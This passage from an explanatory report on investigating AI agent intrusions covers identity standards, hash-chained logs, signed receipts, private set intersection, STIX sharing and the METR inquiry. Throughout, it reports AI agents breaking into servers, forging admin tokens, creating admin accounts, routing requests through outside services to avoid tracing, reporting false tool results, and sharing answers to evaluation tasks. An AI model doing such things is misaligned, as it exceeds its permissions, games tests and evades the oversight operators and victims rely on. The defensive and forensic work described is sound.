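WIMSE generalizes the SPIFFE model. API Evangelist, a commentary site, counts eight revisions of the WIMSE architecture since April 2024 and reports no finished standard. The credential format's editors hoped to finish before the IETF's November meeting, according to minutes of its July meeting. The IETF audit proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, is further behind, as it is a request for a session to discuss forming a working group.

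NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its February concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a project to demonstrate how to identify agents and control their access, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still calls the project "potential". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

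There is very little measured evidence that these identifiers help people investigate agents. Kasselman and colleagues call SPIFFE widely deployed but give no figures. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records an April meeting where the company Vouched demonstrated MCPI, its own proposal for agent identity, including the audit trail it produces. The demonstration doesn't show how the trail would hold up in a break-in. ALASTOR, which labels its records with request identifiers, has been tested with measurements, but on an online shop without agents.

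### Chaining records together

Identifiers connect records, but they don't stop anyone from changing the records later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short value, and each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

Here || means joining two pieces of text end to end. An example simple enough to work by hand uses the remainder after dividing by 97 as a toy function, starts with h₀ = 0, and includes only the amount from each record.

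| Record | Amount | Joined number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant sets a price limit | €150 | 0150 | 53 |
| 2. Sub-agent chooses a fare | €120 | 53120 | 61 |
| 3. Function pays | €120 | 61120 | 10 |

If someone later changes the fare in record 2 to €140, that record's hash becomes 81 and the final hash becomes 28. Deleting record 2 changes the final hash to 61. In both cases, anyone who knows that the chain should end in 10 can tell that the records have changed. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so about one change in 97 would go unnoticed. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody can feasibly find a replacement record that gives the same hash.

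The check works only if someone kept the value 10 where neither the log's owner nor an intruder can alter it. Without that copy, a recalculated chain ending in 28 is as consistent as the original. The chain also proves the order in which the system added the records, which may differ from the order of events.

The chain can't prove that a record was true. If the fare was really €720 and the sub-agent reported €120, the chain protects the false figure. It would also have protected the false tool results in the July transcripts, because they were already false when the system wrote them.

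The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If the function paid twice but logged only one payment, the chain still ends in 10. An investigator would find the other payment only in another party's records, such as the airline's.

### Receipts and outside witnesses

Companies can change the logs they keep about their own agents, so *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold signed evidence of what the agents did. The proposal builds on SCITT, an IETF design in which a company signs a record, sends it to an outside log that only allows additions, and gets back a signed receipt. Once the log issues the receipt, neither the company nor the log's operator can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form.

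Such logs usually arrange hashes in a tree instead of a single chain. The log hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash covers every record. Proving that a log of a million records contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different people. Outside witnesses guard against this by comparing the top values they each received. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several logs and checking that the logs agree. They also want evidence of what software was running when a record was produced, since a receipt can't establish that.

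Receipts are most useful when an agent takes over a machine partway through a campaign. Suppose the machine gets a receipt every minute, on the minute, and an agent gains control at 12:00:30. Records up to 12:00:00 remain reliable, but those from the next 30 seconds are in doubt. At the median pace Unit 42 measured, one command every 1.4 seconds, an agent could run about 20 commands in that time. A high-risk system should therefore get receipts more often, or send each record off the machine before taking the action it describes.

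A valid signature shows which key signed something, not who was using the key. By 13 July, agents had obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens, and the server accepted tokens that the agents signed with it. A separate list of every token the server had issued would have exposed these tokens, because they wouldn't have been on it. The list wouldn't have exposed the administrator token that agents obtained on 26 June, because a flaw caused Artifactory to issue that token itself.

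### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, which OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software. Everything the workloads did with it would appear under the same name in the server's log. Finding that credential on two actions would barely change the odds that they came from the same agent, because nearly every other agent would match too.

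OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. That closed a route to administrator access, but OpenAI's list of changes for those days doesn't include a separate identity for each run. On 9 July the rebuilt server issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, which are hardly more useful to an investigator than shared tokens.

Agents also created their own identities. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The account names help investigators follow what happened after each account appeared, but connecting an account to a run requires a record of which run created it.

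NIST sees the same problem when users give agents their passwords, because a company serving the public may then be unable to tell an agent from its user. The standards group FIDO is working on ways to tie an agent's login to its user's, but this work is still at an early stage.

### Requests outside the intended path

Trace IDs and delegation tokens depend on each program passing them on. An agent that writes its own network commands can accidentally leave them out. The trace would then show that the agent ran a command, but not which systems the command reached.

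The trace also breaks when agents reach a system through another service. On 11 July, agents reached Hugging Face's public API through a third-party screenshot service. The request came from that service's browser, and the service had no reason to pass on an identifier from OpenAI. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

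A company can still learn something from a missing identifier inside its own network. If every approved program has a verified name, the company should flag or refuse any request without one. This check would work well on a package server that only a known set of workloads should use, but it would be useless on a public website, where ordinary visitors don't have such names either. It also can't catch an intruder who has taken over an approved program and acts under its name.

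Anyone running an open-weight model can remove the identifiers, because they control the software that attaches them. An attacker using a hosted model can do the same, but the provider still has a log of the requests. A rule that all agents must carry IDs would therefore mostly identify agents whose operators obey the law. It would still help with accidents and hijacked company agents, and in July the agents belonged to a company that had good reason to want them identified.

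### What identifiers reveal about users

An identifier that lets an investigator follow an agent across services also lets companies do so. If Maria's assistant uses one permanent ID at a pharmacy, a law firm and a job site, the three could compare logs and learn a great deal about her. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that even a trace ID without her name can reveal that a task exists and its rough size. Passing on the delegation chain can also reveal who took part earlier, at least by pseudonym. They note that companies already use such traces to profile accounts, and attackers use them to study targets.

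Storing only a hash of each record in the outside log keeps the contents private, though the receipt still shows that something happened and when. The hash should also cover a random value. Otherwise, someone who suspects that a record contains "Maria, approved" could hash those words and check for a match.

Maria's employer could also give her a different identifier at each service, computed with a secret key k:

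ID = H(k || user || service)

The pharmacy and the law firm would then have values that look unrelated, and only the employer could connect them. But two victims of the same campaign couldn't discover the link by comparing logs. They would have to ask the key holder, who might be slow to answer or might be the attacker.

Separate identifiers still seem the better default, because most people's requests never become part of an investigation. The employer has to be able to work out whose identifier appears in a log for at least as long as the service keeps that log. If the employer replaces the key every month and destroys the old one, a pharmacy that discovers a theft six weeks after it happened will have an identifier that nobody can trace.

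## Sharing evidence between organizations

An investigator can't use an identifier if the only company able to trace it never sees it. In July, for example, Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server that only OpenAI could have recognized. Companies can find matches like this without giving each other access to their logs, but they have to agree on what to exchange and in what form.

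### What each party needs from the others

| Party | What it can supply | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | What the intruder touched, and which attempts worked | Who ran the agents, and what else they can still reach |
| Cloud host | Which customer had a machine or address at a given moment | The address and exact time, before its own records expire |
| Model provider | The agents' instructions, tool calls and sometimes reasoning | A credential, hostname or time to search for |
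| Intermediary, such as a storage or link-shortening service | Stored files, upload times, and the accounts that read them | Which of its millions of items matter |

Everyone except the victim may be unaware that anything is wrong. The model provider often has the best evidence of the attacker's purpose. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the 2025 espionage campaign and argues that sharing between AI companies and the government is therefore essential. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has a transcript, and the other three parties have to reconstruct the campaign without one.

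### The least that can reveal a match

Two companies can often discover that they are investigating the same campaign by comparing five kinds of information.

| Item | Form in which to send it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A fingerprint (hash) | Strangers may have found the same leaked key |
| Hostname | A masked value, for private matching | The name may come from a customer's ordinary traffic |
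| Account name | A masked value that includes the name of the service | Names such as "admin" are common |
| Payload | A hash of the decoded contents | Changing one character changes the hash, and public tools turn up everywhere |
| Time window | First and last times in UTC, with the likely clock error | Something else is always happening on a busy system |

Investigators need to decode payloads before hashing them, because the July agents used hundreds of encodings and the same script has a different hash in each. A time window is weak evidence by itself, but it narrows the search and helps rule out an address that has since been reassigned. Investigators can weigh any matches with the odds used in record linkage, then ask the other company for the few records that produced them.

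In July the companies didn't find their matches until a week after the intrusion ended. An earlier comparison would have been valuable, since agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on the 19th. But when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, it had no reason to suspect its own agents, so it had no reason to search its agents' records. Companies therefore have to compare records routinely, because the company that holds the evidence may not know to look for it.

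### Why a plain hash is not enough

A fingerprint protects a long random credential well. If the credential has 128 random bits, a computer testing ten billion guesses a second would need about 10²¹ years to try every possible value.

Hashing doesn't protect an internet address. IPv4 addresses, the older kind and still very common, have only 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A fast computer could hash all of them in less than half a second and find the one that matches. Account names and hostnames are guessable too, since people choose names like "build-bot". Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from testing guesses, but both companies need the key to compare values, so either could use it to test guesses about the other's list.

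Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties find the values their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The version below uses the same mathematics as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which web browsers use when setting up encrypted connections.

Alder, the online shop from the first section, has three addresses from the night of the break-in, one of which belongs to its own backup. Cedar, the note service, has the addresses of the two agents and, in this version, of one unrelated customer.

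1. Both companies use the same public function to turn each address into a number.
2. Alder raises each of its numbers to a secret power, here 3, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. It sends the results, 8, 27 and 28, to Cedar.
3. Cedar raises each of these to its own secret power, here 7, again keeps the remainder after dividing by 47, and returns 12, 21 and 17 in the same order.
4. Cedar does the same to its own three numbers and sends Alder the results, 34, 25 and 9, in random order.
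5. Alder raises those to the power 3, which gives 12, 21 and 24, and looks for numbers that appear in both final lists.

| Address | Held by | Starting number | After Alder's power | After Cedar's power | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.8 | Both | 2 | 8 | 34 | 12 |
| 198.51.100.23 | Both | 3 | 27 | 25 | 21 |
| 192.0.2.5 | Alder | 6 | 28 | – | 17 |
| 198.51.100.90 | Cedar | 7 | – | 9 | 24 |

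The numbers 12 and 21 match because the order of the two powers doesn't matter: (x³)⁷ = (x⁷)³. Alder learns that the machines behind the refused and accepted logins both used Cedar that night, so it has good reason to ask about the note. It doesn't learn the unrelated customer's address, because testing a guess would require Cedar's secret power. Cedar learns only how many addresses Alder has. With numbers this small, either company could find the other's secret by trying every power, so real systems of this type use numbers more than 600 digits long.

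The method assumes that both companies submit honest lists. If Alder submitted all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, it would learn every address on Cedar's list, so Cedar should limit the length of the lists it accepts. The method also finds only exact matches, so "Build-Bot" and "build-bot" would not match unless both companies first converted names to lower case. To match an address only within the same hour, each company can combine the address and hour into one value, such as "203.0.113.8, 02:00". For events near the start or end of an hour, they should also add a value with the neighboring hour, because their clocks may disagree.

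### A common format for the results

Once companies decide to share findings openly, they need a format that other companies' software can read. The usual one is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), whose current version, 2.1, dates from 2021. A STIX file contains objects and the links between them. Several are useful for a campaign:

- **Observed Data** records what somebody saw, with the first and last times, a count, and references to items such as addresses or files.
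- **Indicator** contains a pattern that others can search for.
- **Campaign** gives a name, a description, an objective, and the first and last times of activity.
- **Sighting** states that somebody saw a given indicator or campaign, and can point to the Observed Data behind the statement.

Cedar's Observed Data would contain the note's web address, a count of two, and the corrected times 02:14:50 and 02:15:40. Cedar can create that object without deciding whether the two visits belonged to a break-in. If Alder defines a campaign, Cedar can add a Sighting that points to the note, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the campaign later turns out to be two campaigns, someone can withdraw the Sighting without changing the observation.

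STIX 2.1 has no standard object for an agent's run or its reasoning. Its field for an account's credential is meant to hold the credential in clear text. Companies can add their own fields for run IDs and fingerprints, but recipients' software won't be able to interpret them without prior agreement.

TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the usual way to send these files. A server keeps them in collections, each with its own list of who may read or add to it. A member's software downloads everything added since its last request over an encrypted web connection. Software that checks once an hour can be up to an hour behind, which is tolerable for reconstruction but slow for stopping an agent that issues a command every second or two.

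### How reliable the shared files are

Preparing a useful file takes longer than sending it. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organizations who routinely write and share threat reports. Fifteen processed their logs with scripts, 13 analyzed them by hand, and only three used language models. Seventeen worried about exposing private information, and 13 had trouble picking out relevant events from noisy logs. The sample is small, but the answers help explain why, in another study the paper cites, 67% of security vendors analyzed threats and only 17% shared what they found.

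Vasan and colleagues then tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 could help. Each model read records of malware running in a test machine and listed the indicators. The models found between 25% and 31% of the 1,472 indicators in the 45 records, and between 51% and 78% of what they reported was correct. A simple rule that reported everything in the record found every indicator but also reported 15,019 false ones. Many recipients automatically block whatever appears on a shared list, so one harmless file on it can cause trouble at every company that subscribes.

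In another test, the models wrote a finished analysis up as STIX. A standard program could read every file, and the files included every finding the models were given. The models did much worse at linking software, techniques and file hashes. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each found all 38 correct links, but reported 67 and 73 links in total. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 48, of which 34 were correct. A false link in a shared file can misdirect every recipient's investigation instead of just one company's, and recipients may take each other's agreement as confirmation.

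The models made these mistakes when reading each input in a single pass. Newer models working in steps would probably do better. Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring a cited finding for each link, much as *HunterAgent* checks proposed steps against surviving records.

Official channels can be slow too. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the government has had to upgrade its unclassified sharing tool to address problems with data quality and timeliness. In July, the agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access in under 13 hours. A report that takes an analyst two days to prepare would have come too late to stop that intrusion, though it could still help other victims work out what happened.

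### Laws and bodies for sharing

In the United States, the main law on such sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with the government or one another. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Act also limits public-records requests for shared information and restricts regulators' use of it.

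The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in early November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years and the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

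The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thinks the uncertainty may have deterred companies that were still deciding whether to start sharing. His members had already committed to sharing, so he is better placed to report on them than on other companies. He also thinks the Act's definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to update them.

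Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where members exchange warnings. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot in September in which OpenAI works with the ISAC for state and local governments. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, but in February 2026 a CISA official knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also set up a council called ANCHOR-CI for companies that run critical infrastructure. The council's charter drops the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

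Other recent efforts deal with different problems. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July, coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Fixing a flaw protects future victims, but two organizations that have already been attacked can't learn from a list of flaws that the same agents attacked both. In October the White House announced a task force to coordinate its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, notes that the task force doesn't include CISA, which has the most relevant experience.

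The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of more than 120 organizations proposed in August, comes closer to what investigators need. According to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organizations, and governance that no single vendor controls. Near misses matter because OpenAI had several before July. For example, the internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May would have been worth reporting even though nobody yet knew of a victim. But members would have to be willing to report embarrassing events that nobody else had noticed.

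The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement could help if an attacker divides work among several members' models, as in the campaign against the Mexican government. It wouldn't have covered sharing between OpenAI and Hugging Face or Modal, which weren't members.

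The EU relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive requires many companies, including cloud providers, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports go to authorities, which must also warn other affected member states. An official who received two reports might connect them, but only if they had identifying details in common.

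The voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor might discover that a company's agents had attacked somebody, but auditors normally report to their client rather than to the victim.

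That month the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could carry an urgent warning about an accident, but it would be much less useful in a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, where Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the attackers.

### What outsiders found without special access

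Investigators can learn a lot from public records when no company shares its own. On the last weekend of September 2026, a team at Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted Australian government and other websites since March. Their report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), uses only public data, mostly from web archives and a service that opens links on request and publishes a report on each.

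The agents seem to have started with ordinary research questions, for example about prescriptions in Australia. When they couldn't get the data, they had outside services fetch pages for them, and those services left public reports. Majid and colleagues found requests to a test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website. Some returned data, all of it already public as far as the team knows. The team also found requests for files that could expose a climate website's settings, and an apparent attempt to make a US Department of Education database return extra records. They found no evidence that either had worked.

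Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The websites' own logs could settle much of this by showing what each request returned. But the requests would appear to come from the outside services, so the websites would need OpenAI's transcripts to learn which agent had made them and why. The public data showed that the companies and agencies had records to compare, but it couldn't replace that comparison.

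Deleted pages also limit what outsiders can learn. The team's evidence includes a wiki post from 21 June in which an agent asked for exact Australian prescription figures. An administrator later deleted the post, but a copy survives on Collusion.wiki, which documents the agents' activity. A report published there found that OpenAI's agents had used several outside websites to share answers to web-research tasks OpenAI was testing them on, according to Swarm traces. The agents that had tried to use Parse, the startup whose staff later found the chains of links, belonged to the same group.

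An outsider who finds such material has to decide what to publish. Swarm traces omits credentials, personal information and, at Hugging Face's request, user names and details of the company's internal systems. It also omits the names of the link shorteners and any undecoded material. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for another company to search the published data for its own users.

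### The terms of METR's investigation

METR had far better access but less freedom. OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions that the investigation covered. The causes of the behavior, OpenAI's own inquiry and the later takeover of its infrastructure were out of scope. The team couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the activity. METR took no payment apart from the API credits.

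METR and OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public report, which paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The public report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions.

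That statement is useful, but readers have to trust it. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Few investigators are so open about such pressure, though it can still influence a report after it is disclosed.

Some critics say that work on these terms shouldn't count as independent, because OpenAI chose the questions, controlled publication and will decide whom to invite next time. They would prefer an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The board has the legal power to demand records, sets its own scope and publishes without the airline's permission. Airlines and manufacturers help it gather facts but don't write its conclusions.

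The argument for voluntary access is that it let METR examine the evidence when no US agency had an established process for doing so. METR's team arrived on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI named itself. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they reported gaps. An agency with legal powers would still have needed the company's engineers to explain the data, and a company that expected a hostile inquiry might keep fewer records.

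The limits on scope and publication were larger problems here than access to OpenAI's records, and an invitation from the company doesn't solve either. OpenAI could also give METR only its own evidence, whereas an official investigator with legal powers could require OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and the storage provider to preserve their records, and then compare them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep voluntary visits for most incidents and use compulsory powers when agents have crossed into another organization's systems.

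### Objections to sharing

**Privacy.** Logs contain information about customers uninvolved in the attack, and removing names may not be enough to protect them or the victim. Vasan and colleagues hid 92 identifying values in four incident reports and asked models to remove them. When told to put privacy first, the models missed at most three, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 harmless values. When told to keep the report useful, they missed between three and ten, and left in at least half of the phrases that hinted at the victim's industry, size or region. Private set intersection avoids most of this problem at the matching stage because the organizations don't exchange reports. When people need to read the evidence, a person still has to decide what to remove.

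**Liability.** A company that admits its agents broke into another's systems may be sued. The 2015 Act protects it from liability for sharing records, but not for the conduct those records reveal. The Act therefore helps a victim like Hugging Face more than an operator like OpenAI, even though operators' evidence is usually more valuable. Hiding an incident is also risky, since victims and outsiders may find out anyway. One possible remedy is to copy air-accident law, which keeps the safety board's conclusions out of damages suits but lets the injured party prove its case with other evidence.

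Transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and OpenAI cited intellectual property for several of its redactions. But fingerprints, hostnames and times reveal almost nothing about a model, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse to look for a match, though a better one for limiting how transcripts are shared afterward, for example by letting an outside team read them on the company's premises.

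**Legal privilege.** Companies often have their lawyers commission an investigation so that the results stay confidential in court. Showing the report to others can weaken that protection. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and noted how widely the bank had circulated it. The 2015 Act has safeguards against losing privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes, but they apply to information given to the federal government, not to another company. Privilege generally doesn't cover underlying facts, such as a server's name, so companies can reduce the risk by sharing facts from their logs and keeping the lawyers' analysis separate.

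Attackers can use a published list of indicators to learn what defenders have noticed, then change their addresses and tools within minutes. Publishing live credentials is worse, since anyone can use them. Companies should therefore replace stolen credentials before publishing anything, and share new indicators in closed groups first. But withholding such material doesn't keep it from attackers if it is already public. The Swarm traces team found links containing Hugging Face's credentials that were already public.
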